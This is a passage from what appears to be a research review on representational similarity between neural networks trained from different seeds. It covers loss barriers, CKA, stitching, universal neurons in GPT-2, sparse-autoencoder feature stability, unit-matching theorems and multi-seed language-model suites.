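Networks may acquire most of their similarity early, but further training often doesn't remove the remaining differences. An experiment in *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) suggests why. The researchers trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 to a chosen point, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. Both copies then trained on the same examples in the same order, so only the change in weights could make them diverge.

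At the end they mixed the weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$ of the two copies in every proportion and measured the loss barrier,

$$B=\max_{0<\alpha<1}\Big[\ell\big(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\big)-\alpha\,\ell(\theta)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss. A high barrier means that the copies have ended in separate valleys of the loss landscape, with worse networks in between.

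Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same disturbances had much less effect even 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only disturbances about a tenth as large as the initial weights had any effect. Reordering the units didn't remove the barriers, so the copies probably weren't just the same solution with the units in a different order. Earlier and larger disturbances also made the copies' last hidden layers differ more, as measured by a version of CKA.

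These findings are compatible with the early rise in similarity. In the first small part of training, networks acquire the broad structure they share, and each settles into one valley. Later training improves the network within that valley but rarely moves it to another. Kwok and colleagues found that a wider, shallower network was more stable, which fits the effect of width, but none of their settings removed the sensitivity at the start of training.

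*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested whether a long period of shared training removes earlier differences. It used 20 pairs of small convolutional networks, and the two networks in each pair started from identical weights. One trained on handwritten digits 0 to 4 for ten epochs and then on 5 to 9 for ten more, while the other trained on the two sets in the reverse order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same order.

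Mutlu measured the remaining difference as one minus the average CKA of two hidden layers. After 10,000 shared training steps, it was 0.153. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 98.6% and 98.5% on average, but gave different answers on 2.7% of the test images. In a separate run, five pairs continued to 50,000 steps, roughly ten times as much training as the networks had received before the shared phase, and their difference rose from 0.153 to 0.190. Five pairs are too few to establish a steady increase, but the difference clearly wasn't shrinking.

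The result didn't depend on learning different digits first. When the two early tasks were upright and rotated versions of all ten digits, a difference of 0.165 remained after 10,000 steps. The difference may persist partly because a ReLU unit that outputs zero for an input learns nothing from that input, which could let some units keep traces of earlier training. With a ReLU variant that always allows some learning, the difference at 50,000 steps was 0.115 instead of 0.155. It was smaller in all five pairs, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

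Mutlu's experiment did not include a pair of networks that learned the digits in the same task order but with the examples shuffled differently. The results of Kwok and colleagues suggest that such a pair might also have remained different. The experiment shows that early differences can survive shared training, but it does not show how much of the difference came from reversing the tasks. It also used a very easy dataset and a small network, so the size of the effect may not carry over to harder datasets or larger networks.

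### Do the remaining differences matter?

Some of the lasting differences have little practical effect. In Mutlu's experiment, new linear classifiers trained on the frozen hidden layers reached nearly the same accuracy for both training histories when they had 500 examples per digit. With 50 examples per digit, accuracy was about 0.6 percentage points higher for one history.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, tested whether one network can use another's hidden layers. They connected the lower layers of network B to the upper layers of network A through a simple trainable layer $s$, and measured the increase in loss or error:

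$$\text{penalty}_\ell=\min_s\,\mathcal L\big(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ B_{\le\ell}\big)-\mathcal L(A).$$

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds could be joined at any depth by a connecting layer. This raised error by at most about three percentage points, even where the networks' CKA similarity was very low. Results were much worse when the lower half was untrained, so the connecting layer wasn't simply learning the task.

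Bansal and colleagues also stitched lower layers from epochs 40, 80 and 160 of training to the upper layers from epoch 80. The longer the lower layers had trained, the better the combined network performed. Late training had refined the lower layers without making them unusable for the upper layers from epoch 80. But stitching is a lenient test, because the upper layers can ignore any part of the lower layers' output that they don't need. It shows only that the features useful for the current task remain compatible.

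The differences that remain after long training can matter when the task changes. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small transformers that differed only in seed. The training data contained facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but no coordinates. After 656,000 steps, the final losses all lay within a 5% band. They then trained every model on a new geometric task, where the cities in each question were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on questions that mixed the two groups. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% across the models.

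Differences in the hidden layers explained much of this range. When Yang and Park trained two weak models to reproduce a strong model's fifth-layer activations, the weak models' accuracy on the new task rose to 27% and 28%. Training them to reproduce the strong model's predictions made their outputs more like its own but left their accuracy at about 7%. Long training had therefore made the models nearly equal in loss, but they still arranged the cities differently.

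In the same study, Yang and Park examined whether the initial weights or the order of the data produces such differences. They combined the initial weights of ten runs with each other's data orders. The outcome depended on the particular combination, and a run's success didn't predict how well its initial weights would do with other data orders or how well its data order would do with other initial weights.

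### Early similarity and the constraint account

The evidence from hidden layers mostly supports Kapoor and colleagues' objection to the constraint account. Image networks and the 160-million-parameter Pythia models improved for most of training without becoming much more alike, and Mehrer and colleagues' networks grew less alike.

Yet early similarity is consistent with the contravariance principle. A lower loss leaves fewer possible solutions, but the networks that training finds among them can still be further apart, as with harder tasks. Early similarity does undermine the principle as an explanation of why trained networks are alike, because most of the similarity was already there when the loss still allowed many worse solutions.

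The objection is weaker where it treats early learning as separate from the task. During the sharp-convergence phase, language models learn how often each token occurs, which is already part of predicting the next token. Models trained from different seeds learn the same frequencies because this part of the task is easy and has one best solution. Shared data statistics and a shared task are therefore the same cause here. The distinction is clearer for image networks, since Kapoor and colleagues also saw the early rise in similarity without labels.

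The constraint account explains similarity in predictions better than similarity in hidden layers. The larger Pythia models' predictions slowly became more similar as their loss fell, while the smallest models' did not, as one would expect if good solutions are few and only models with enough capacity can reach them. But many different hidden layers can produce the single best set of next-token probabilities, so similar predictions don't require similar hidden layers.

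It remains possible that the hidden layers of larger models also move closer together late in training. Kapoor and colleagues tracked different seeds of only one Pythia size, using a measure that gives little weight to minor directions. Repeating the comparison at all five sizes, with a calibrated measure that is sensitive to those directions, would show whether the hidden layers become more similar late in training, as the predictions do.

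## Are individual units shared, or only the subspaces they span?

Most of the evidence so far concerns whole layers, which can be very similar without having matching units. Li and colleagues looked for matches between single units, between a unit and a few others, and between groups of units. They trained four networks based on AlexNet to classify ImageNet photographs. The networks differed only in their initial weights and reached accuracies of 58.65% to 58.84%.

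### One unit, a few units or a group

In the one-to-one comparison, many units had no close match. The table shows the share of units in one network whose correlation with every unit in the same layer of another network was 0.5 or lower.

| Convolutional layer | Number of units | Units without a partner above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
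| 5 | 256 | 75% |

A threshold of 0.5 is lenient, because a correlation of 0.5 means one unit accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance. Correlations in the first layer ranged from nearly 1 for the best pairs to about 0.3 for the worst. Li and colleagues also tried mutual information, which detects nonlinear relationships that correlation can miss, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

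Matching units can differ greatly in how strongly they activate. A second-layer unit that responded to horizontal lines had an average activation of 122 in one network, while similar units in two other networks averaged about 27.

For the one-to-many comparison, Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. Predicting a unit took an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the second layer, this sparse prediction was nearly as accurate as one that could use all 256 units. A unit without a single counterpart in the other network may therefore still correspond to a small group of units there.

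In the third to fifth layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not fully explain why. The networks may have little in common there, or the fitting procedure may have failed. A mild penalty reduced the error in the third layer from 0.434 to 0.383, so the unpenalised fit was probably not the best available.

The many-to-many comparison put the units of both networks into one graph, linked those with correlated responses, and divided the graph into clusters. One cluster in the second layer contained four units from one network and three from the other, all of which responded to green objects. Other clusters contained units from only one network.

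### A stricter test for groups of units

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, turned the idea of matching groups into an exact test. Take a group $X$ of units from one network and a group $Y$ from the same layer of another, and write $z_x$ for the activation vector of unit $x$. The groups form an $\varepsilon$-approximate match if

$$\operatorname{dist}(z_x,\operatorname{span} z_Y)\le\varepsilon\|z_x\|\ \text{ for every }x\in X,\qquad \operatorname{dist}(z_y,\operatorname{span} z_X)\le\varepsilon\|z_y\|\ \text{ for every }y\in Y.$$

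In other words, each unit in either group must equal a weighted sum of the other group's units, to within a relative error of $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the squared error can be at most a quarter of the unit's squared length.

A simple match is one that can't be built by combining smaller matches. In the earlier example of two units turned by 45 degrees, $a$ and $b$ together match $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ exactly. No single unit matches another unless $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.71, so below that value the two pairs form a simple match of four units. Many simple matches with one unit from each network would show that the networks share units. If only large simple matches exist, the networks share subspaces but not units.

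The union of any two matches is also a match, so there is one maximum match that contains all the others. To find it, Wang and colleagues start with all units of both layers and delete every unit that the other network's remaining units can't reproduce. They repeat this until there are no more units to delete. The similarity score is the share of units that remain.

Wang and colleagues applied the test to VGG and ResNet image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with five seeds for each architecture. The score was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. It was higher near the input and sometimes near the output, which they attribute to the networks' shared inputs and similar outputs. Even there, they found few small simple matches, so almost no single unit or small group had a counterpart.

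These results seem to conflict with high CCA scores, but the two measures can disagree completely. Suppose that all the canonical correlations between two layers are 0.8. The mean CCA score is then 0.8, and the part of each unit that lies outside the other network's subspace has relative length

$$\sqrt{1-0.8^2}=0.6 .$$

At $\varepsilon=0.5$ every unit fails, so the matching score is 0. At $\varepsilon=0.6$ every unit passes and the score is 1.

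The matching test also depends on how the shared directions relate to the units. Two layers might share half of their directions, with half of each unit's variance lying in those directions. CCA can combine units freely, so it finds the shared half and gives each of its directions a correlation of 1. The matching test can only keep or discard whole units. Every unit has a relative error of 0.71, so at $\varepsilon=0.5$ the test discards them all. Deleting units also shrinks the subspace available for reproducing the others, so discarding a few can cause more to fail.

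Part of the disagreement may come from whether researchers record activations before or after the nonlinear function. Yamins and Nayebi describe an experiment in which AlexNet-like networks with different seeds predicted each other's activations well when these were recorded before the function, but much less well when they were recorded after it. Wang and colleagues recorded activations after ReLU, as did Li and colleagues for their one-to-many predictions. Wang and colleagues left open whether the networks learn different representations or the test measures similarity poorly.

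### Rotating the units

Permutation scores show more directly whether units match, but they need a baseline, because the best pairing of two sets of arbitrary directions can also have fairly high correlations. Kapoor and colleagues obtained one by applying a random rotation $Q$ to one of the two layers and comparing

$$s_{\text{perm}}(X_1,X_2)\quad\text{with}\quad s_{\text{perm}}(X_1Q,X_2).$$

The rotation doesn't change the Procrustes score, so if the permutation score falls, the original unit directions matched better than random ones. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the convolutional layers of ImageNet networks that differed only in seed.

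| Network | Original units | After random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20–0.72 | 0.15–0.58 |
| ResNet50 | 0.23–0.79 | 0.14–0.74 |
| VGG16 | 0.29–0.75 | 0.18–0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.29–0.80 | 0.17–0.56 |

The lowest and highest scores in each range may come from different layers before and after rotation. Compared layer by layer, ResNet18's scores before and after rotation differed by 10% to 202%. These percentages must be relative to the rotated score, since no score can fall by more than 100% of its own value. The original units therefore scored about three times as high as the rotated ones in one layer, but only about 10% higher in another.

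The networks have privileged axes, but a permutation score of 0.5 or 0.6 is weak evidence of matching units unless the rotated score is much lower. When a few directions carry most of a layer's variance, many random mixtures of units follow those directions and therefore correlate. Privileged axes don't depend on labels, since rotation also lowered the average score by 15% in ResNet50 networks trained without labels.

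In vision transformers, rotation made no measurable difference, probably because Kapoor and colleagues measured the residual stream, the running sum that carries activations from one block of the network to the next. Each block reads the stream through one weight matrix and adds its output through another. These matrices can largely undo a rotation of the stream, so its axes have little special meaning. ReLU, by contrast, acts on each unit separately, so applying it before a rotation generally gives a different result from applying it afterwards. Yamins and Nayebi therefore expect privileged axes inside a transformer's blocks, where individual neurons pass through a nonlinear function.

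### Universal neurons in language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, searched for matching neurons inside those blocks. They compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, using 100 million tokens of text. They counted a neuron as universal if its best correlation with a neuron in each of the other four models was, on average, more than 0.5 higher than its best correlation with randomly mixed neurons. Nandan and colleagues later adapted this test. If a neuron's correlation with the random mixtures reaches 0.3, its best matches among real neurons must average more than 0.8.

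In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal. In GPT-2 small, about 1,500 of roughly 37,000 did (4.16%). The larger model thus had a smaller number of universal neurons as well as a smaller proportion. But size can't be the only cause, because Pythia-160m has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small, and only 1.26% of its neurons were universal.

A universal neuron's best correlation was on average only about 0.1 higher in the most similar of the four other models than in the least similar, so a neuron with a counterpart in one model usually had one in all of them. Its best match also tended to be at a similar depth.

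Many universal neurons had a recognisable role. Some responded to a particular letter, some fired when the previous token contained a comma, and others responded to medical text. One lowered the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of detectors for a single feature. The activations of other neurons were closer to a bell curve.

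Nandan and colleagues followed five GPT-2 small models through training and found that the share of neurons counted as universal depends strongly on the threshold. At their last checkpoint, three-quarters of the way through, 11.3% of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. They counted matches separately for each pair of models instead of averaging over four, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of Gurnee and colleagues.

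More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, and the share exceeded 90% in the last two layers. The small increase in the number of universal neurons during training therefore came mostly from additions to a stable group.

These few neurons may also affect the models' predictions disproportionately. When Nandan and colleagues set the outputs of universal neurons to zero, the predictions changed substantially, most of all when the neurons were in the first layer. They report that doing the same to all the other neurons changed little. That is hard to believe, because it would mean the models barely need about 95% of their neurons. The comparison would be worth repeating with equal numbers of neurons in each group.

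### More features than units

Perhaps most units don't match because a single unit is the wrong thing to compare. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. This works if few features are present at once. A unit might respond to parts of both cats and cars, and another network could have the same features but represent them with different combinations of units.

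Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, worked out how this lowers the permutation score. Let $Z$ hold the values of $F$ uncorrelated features of equal variance, and let two layers of $N<F$ units be $Y_A=ZA$ and $Y_B=ZB$. Column $a_i$ of $A$ and column $b_j$ of $B$, each scaled to length one, contain the weights with which a unit mixes the features. Then

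$$\operatorname{corr}(y_{A,i},\,y_{B,j})=a_i^\top b_j .$$

A unit that represents one feature alone has a correlation of $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$ with a unit that mixes that feature equally with two others. If the units in one network mix features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while those in the other mix 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on, the best correlation between a unit in one network and any unit in the other is only 0.5.

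Superposition can hide similarity between subspaces as well as between individual units. When networks have more features than units, different mixtures of the same features generally span different subspaces, so subspace scores fall too. In the second case, both networks contain the same features, but the first network's units can predict only half the variance of a typical unit in the other network.

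The usual tool for separating the features is the sparse autoencoder, introduced earlier. It encodes a model's activations for one input, $h$, as a longer list of feature values, $z$, and then reconstructs them:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

Training makes $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping $z$ sparse, either with a penalty or by zeroing all but its $k$ largest values. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction in activation space that represents one feature.

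Longon and colleagues first tested this on toy networks that compressed 64 known features, each present 10% of the time, into 8, 16 or 32 units. Networks with different seeds arranged their shared features differently, and almost no unit had a mixture of features that correlated above 0.5 with that of any unit in the other network. The researchers then trained a separate autoencoder on each network and compared the recovered features by soft matching. The score rose sharply for networks with 16 and 32 units, coming close to 1 in the larger ones. It fell for networks with 8 units, perhaps because the two seeds had kept different features.

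Longon and colleagues then compared ImageNet networks trained from different seeds. Soft matching rose in a deep layer of ResNet50 and in both tested layers of a vision transformer, but it fell in an intermediate layer of ResNet50. They suggest that this layer has simpler features with little superposition, so the autoencoders' errors outweighed their benefit. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

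The transformer result also has a simpler explanation. Longon and colleagues recorded the output that a block adds to the residual stream, which has no obvious privileged axes, so raw units would match poorly even without superposition. Any method that found meaningful directions would improve the score.

Regression gave mixed results. Autoencoder features from one network generally predicted the other network's raw units better than the first network's raw units did. But when Longon and colleagues used autoencoder features for both networks, the score was usually lower than for raw units. They acknowledge that they can't observe superposition directly in real networks, and that the autoencoders may be creating new features instead of recovering existing ones.

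### When the autoencoder has its own seed

Autoencoders also start from random weights. Paulo and Belrose showed in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same model and data can learn substantially different features when only their seeds differ. A feature that appears in one network's autoencoder but not in another's may therefore be present in both networks.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by training 96 autoencoders on the same layer of one GPT-2 model. They used the same data in the same order, so only the autoencoders' initial weights differed. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. A feature counted as reappearing in another autoencoder if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the direction of any feature there.

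On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Two identical copies of GPT-2, each with its own autoencoder, would therefore seem to share only about three-quarters of their features. Any comparison between differently seeded networks should be judged against that ceiling rather than 100%.

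Unstable features were active less often than stable ones and contributed less to the autoencoder's reconstruction of GPT-2's activations. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many as in the comparison with stable features. Unstable features mostly responded to surface details. Automatically written descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of them but only 11% of stable features. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, which levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

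Unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but the subspaces they spanned did. The main directions of one autoencoder's unstable features accounted for nearly as much of a second autoencoder's unstable features as the second's own main directions did. This close match is more informative than the amount of overlap, which alone would be weak evidence. The unstable features had an effective rank of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, and two random subspaces of that size would each account for about 60% of the other.

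Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using artificial 32-dimensional activations built from 100 known features. Eighty features had their own directions, while the other 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders with different seeds almost always recovered the 80, but the features they found in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe the plane about equally well, and the seed determines which set an autoencoder learns. The experiment doesn't show that this mechanism accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

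Even when networks share a subspace, they can use it differently. In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, Truong and Phan (2026) trained five small networks on handwritten digits until images of the same digit had nearly the same activations. The networks' last hidden layers shared a low-dimensional subspace after rotation. Yet when Truong and Phan applied one network's output weights to another's activations, the pattern of outputs still showed which network the weights came from in all 20 ordered pairs.

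### When a hard task forces units to match

So far, units seem to match only in part, and no measurement explains why they should match at all. Yamins and Nayebi prove that they must match under certain conditions. Their theorem connects a weak form of similarity, in which a linear map plus a constant turns one layer into the other, with a strong form, in which individual units match except for their order and scale.

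Let $z$ be the weighted sums that enter ReLU in one layer of network A, and suppose that the corresponding sums in network B are $Ez$, where $E$ is such a map and loses no information. Suppose a second map of this kind, $E'$, connects the next layers. Then

$$E'\big(W_A\,\text{ReLU}(z)+b_A\big)=W_B\,\text{ReLU}(Ez)+b_B .$$

The left side has a kink, a sudden change of slope, wherever one of A's units switches on, at $z_j=0$. The right side has kinks where B's units switch on, at $(Ez)_i=0$. The map $E'$ can neither remove a kink nor create one, so the kinks must be in the same places. It follows that for each unit $j$ of A there is a unit $i$ of B with

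$$(Ez)_i=\alpha z_j$$

for some constant $\alpha$. B's unit is then a rescaled copy of A's.

In the 45-degree example, A's units switch on at $a=0$ and $b=0$, and B's at $a+b=0$ and $a-b=0$. The kinks are in different places, so the next layers can't be linearly related if they use these units. Two networks may have linearly related activations in one layer without matching units, but the mismatch will keep the next layer's activations from being linearly related.

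The argument covers only units that the network uses, which are those that switch on for some inputs but not others and that the next layer depends on. Yamins and Nayebi define a task's difficulty by the smallest number of used units, $m$, that the layer needs to reach a given loss. In a layer of $d$ units, the share with an exact match is at least $m/d$. If the task needs 60 units, at least 60% must match in a layer of 100, but only at least 6% in a layer of 1,000. The guarantee therefore weakens as the layer widens, unless the network uses the additional units.

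Under a second theorem, if the final layers of two networks are linearly related and neither network has redundant units, then the units also match in every earlier layer, except at weight settings that have probability zero under a random draw. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering, because the match moves back through the network one layer at a time. But training doesn't draw weights at random, and they say it remains to be shown that training avoids the exceptional settings.

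The approximate version matters more in practice, since real networks never match exactly. If $e$ is the mismatch at the final layer $s$, the share of units in layer $r$ that match with accuracy at least $\theta$ is at least

$$1-\frac{e^2\prod_{\ell=r}^{s-1}L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2\,d_r},$$

where $L_\ell$ limits how much the mismatch can grow from layer $\ell+1$ back to layer $\ell$. Take a layer of 500 units that is five steps from the end, with $e^2=0.01$ and $\theta=0.9$. If every $L_\ell$ is 1, at least 99.8% of the units must match. If every $L_\ell$ is 2, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

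### Do real networks meet the conditions?

Yamins and Nayebi argue that real networks probably use a moderate or large share of their units. Layers are not very wide compared with the variety of ImageNet or human language, and language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that they use the extra capacity. A network can also have many redundant weights without many redundant units. But Yamins and Nayebi haven't measured how many units real tasks require, and they call for experiments that prune or narrow individual layers.

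However, some of the networks studied seem to have been larger than they needed to be. In the CIFAR-5m experiments of Vyas and colleagues, the loss barely improved beyond 128 channels, so networks much wider than that were far from minimal for the task. Guth and colleagues found that about 30 directions accounted for almost all the accuracy of a network with layers of about 128 units. Directions aren't units, but this result suggests that the network had spare capacity even at that width.

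Language models provide a more direct test. Gurnee and colleagues studied neurons inside transformer blocks, where the theory predicts privileged axes, and found that only 1–5% of them matched closely. GPT-2 uses a smoother activation function than ReLU, but Yamins and Nayebi expect their argument to extend to it. If it does, GPT-2 must fall well short of at least one of the argument's conditions. It may have many redundant neurons, or the models may differ too much for the approximate bound to guarantee anything.

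The recurrent networks of Huang and colleagues raise a similar problem, because harder tasks made their dynamics more alike but their weights less alike, even after units were reordered for the best match. Yamins and Nayebi take this as support, because networks can carry out the same computation with weights that differ in scale, or with redundant or unused units. But networks with redundant units aren't minimal, so this explanation also implies that they don't meet the theorem's conditions.

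The theorem is best understood as explaining why a task can give rise to privileged axes. It fits Kapoor and colleagues' finding that ordinary units match better than rotated ones, but it doesn't predict how many units will match in a network of realistic size.

### Evidence for units and evidence for subspaces

The four training conditions differ in how much is known about single units. The table sets the unit-level results beside those for whole layers.

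| Condition | Whole layers and their subspaces | Single units |
|---|---|---|
| Greater width | More alike in most image classifiers, though chance similarity may explain part of the rise in CKA | Fewer universal neurons in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small, but the models also differ in depth |
| Learning a rule instead of memorising | More alike in the later layers | Not measured by Morcos and colleagues; in modular addition, layers matched after rotation but used different Fourier coordinates |
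| Shared training data | Somewhat more alike with shared examples, but substantial similarity without them | Not measured in the experiments that varied the overlap between training sets |
| Longer training | Most similarity appears early, followed by a plateau or a decline | Universal neurons in GPT-2 small rose from 4.7% to 5.7% between the first and third quarters of training |

The most direct evidence about individual units concerns training length, which has a small effect. Nandan and colleagues first measured the networks a quarter of the way through training, so we can't tell from their results whether matching units appear mostly at the start, as similar subspaces do.

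The whole-layer results on memorisation and shared data may not hold for individual units. Measured with PWCCA, networks trained on true labels had more similar later layers than networks trained on random labels, but the scores would have been the same if every unit in the second network of each pair had been replaced by a random mixture of that network's original units. Likewise, rotating the activations of one of two networks trained on overlapping data would not change their CKA score.

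The averaging argument of Guth and colleagues predicts that whole layers, but not single units, become more similar as networks get wider. A unit's best match may improve in a wider layer because there are more candidates, but its best match among rotated units may improve for the same reason. The theorem of Yamins and Nayebi also gives no reason to expect a larger share of units to match, unless the task requires the additional units.

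Researchers could use the rotation test to separate these possibilities by training several seeds at each of several widths. If the gap between the original and rotated permutation scores grew with width, the individual units would be converging. If the Procrustes score rose with width while the gap stayed the same or shrank, wider networks would share more of their geometry but not more of their units.

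## Should the largest current models be expected to converge more strongly?

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of two of the largest current language models that differ only in seed. Any claim about how alike such models would be is therefore an extrapolation from smaller networks, and it needs four premises:

1. In the tested range, larger networks trained from different seeds are more alike.
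2. Whatever makes them more alike keeps working as networks grow further.
3. The largest current models resemble the tested ones in the ways that matter.
4. A similarity score means the same thing at every size.

The claim that the largest current models converge more strongly can be about two runs of one company's training recipe or about models from different companies. Comparisons across random seeds are direct evidence only for the first case. Models from different companies also differ in data, design and later training, and some have been trained on each other's outputs.

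### Where the multi-seed runs stop

Researchers seldom train a large language model more than once, because each run is expensive. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) used three seeds at sizes up to 3.1 billion parameters and describes this as uncommon. It cites two comparisons of training methods, at 1 to 8 billion parameters, that ran each method once.

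The most complete released suite is PolyPythias, which has Pythia models with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of the cost. The two earlier suites they list are 25 MultiBERTs, all of the same size, and ten GPT-2 models, five at each of two sizes. One of the larger GPT-2 runs has a known fault, so *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) left out that run's seed at both sizes.

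Several newer suites reach a billion parameters or more. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models of 14 sizes on 25 collections of text, with three seeds for each combination. They finished all three runs only at 1 billion parameters, and at smaller sizes they stopped the second and third runs after a quarter of the planned training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, released 20 more models with 1 billion parameters, ten that differ in their initial weights and ten in the order of their data. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight seeds at 1.3 billion parameters, and *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three at 3 billion.

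The largest set seems to be the ten 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained at Meta for *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024). The models were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Madaan and colleagues saved 21 checkpoints of each model but, according to van der Wal and colleagues, did not release them.

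| Training runs | Parameters | Seeds per setting | Compared across seeds so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million | 10 | Predictions and answers; hidden layers at 160 and 410 million, with different measures |
| GPT-2 | 124 and 355 million | 5 | Single neurons |
| DataDecide | 4 million to 1 billion | 3 | Benchmark scores, refusals |
| Heineman and colleagues | 1 billion | 10 for initial weights, 10 for data order | Benchmark scores |
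| *Physics of Language Models* | 1.3 billion | 8 | Benchmark scores |
| *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* | 3 billion | 3 | Benchmark scores |
| *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* | 360 million to 3.1 billion | 3 | Loss |
| Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion | 10 | Benchmark scores |

Leading companies mostly don't disclose the size of their best models. But even in 2024, the public models that Madaan and colleagues evaluated included one with 236 billion parameters, which is 34 times the size of each of their own ten models and nearly 600 times the size of the largest PolyPythias.

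The models compared across seeds are further behind the largest current models in ability than their size suggests. After 210 billion tokens of training, the ten 7-billion-parameter models scored 25.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where random guessing scores 25%, and solved 4% of the problems on a school mathematics test. When Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, its MMLU score didn't jump until about 800 billion tokens. No study has yet compared models trained from different random seeds on abilities that appear this late.

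Benchmark scores can't stand in for a comparison of the models themselves, since equally accurate models can get different questions right.

### Does similarity rise with size in the tested range?

Larger image classifiers usually converge more strongly, except when a network is very large for its dataset. In language models, the best evidence concerns outputs. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of larger Pythia models reconverged faster late in training. The evidence on single neurons points the other way, since GPT-2 medium has a smaller share of universal neurons than GPT-2 small.

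Refusals show no clear trend with model size. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave DataDecide models the same safety training and found that the prompts they refused correlated across pretraining seeds at 0.78 for models with 150 million parameters, 0.77 for 300 million and 0.81 for 1 billion. The smaller models may not be a fair comparison because most of the repeated runs at those sizes stopped early.

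The premise that larger models converge more strongly is reasonably secure for the next-token predictions of language models up to 410 million parameters. It is untested for their hidden layers, because researchers have compared the hidden layers of differently seeded Pythia models at two sizes but used a different measure at each.

### Would the cause keep operating?

A trend over a limited range says little about where it ends. Suppose the disagreement between two seeds falls with size as

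$$D(N)=D_\infty+(1-D_\infty)\,N^{-b},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters relative to the smallest model and $D_\infty$ is the disagreement that would remain however large the models became. The Pythia models with ten seeds span a 29-fold range. Over that range, a curve with no floor ($D_\infty=0$, $b=0.2$) and one with a high floor ($D_\infty=0.3$, $b=0.36$) never differ by more than about 0.03. At 236 billion parameters, the first predicts a disagreement of 0.14 and the second 0.32. Five noisy points could hardly tell the two curves apart.

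Knowing what makes networks similar would help more than fitting a curve to measured similarity. If the similarity comes from averaging over units, the differences between networks trained from two seeds should keep shrinking as width increases. But that prediction assumes a fixed length of training, and developers usually train larger models on more data.

The two main suites differ in whether training data grows with model size. Every PolyPythias model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 21,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 730 for the largest. For DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues planned 100 tokens per parameter at every size, so the larger models train for longer. Larger models reconverged faster in Pythia, where only size grows, while the trend in refusals was flat in DataDecide, where data and size grow together. These are different outputs from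 different models, so the contrast proves little, but it is a reason not to assume that the Pythia trend will hold when both data and size grow.

There are still good reasons to expect the trend to continue. Larger models reach a lower loss, and two models close to the lowest possible loss must make similar predictions. Larger models also learn from more varied material. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, small networks that differed only in seed became more alike as the number of tasks grew, and Zhou and colleagues found that separately trained language models became more alike as the amount of text grew. The web contains a huge amount of text and a huge number of tasks. Two companies that both train on it will also share many training examples, which should make their models more alike. This last reason doesn't apply to two runs of one recipe, because they already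 share all their data.

Rare knowledge works against the trend. Suppose a training run learns a given fact with probability $q$, independently of other runs. Two runs then disagree about the fact with probability

$$2q(1-q).$$

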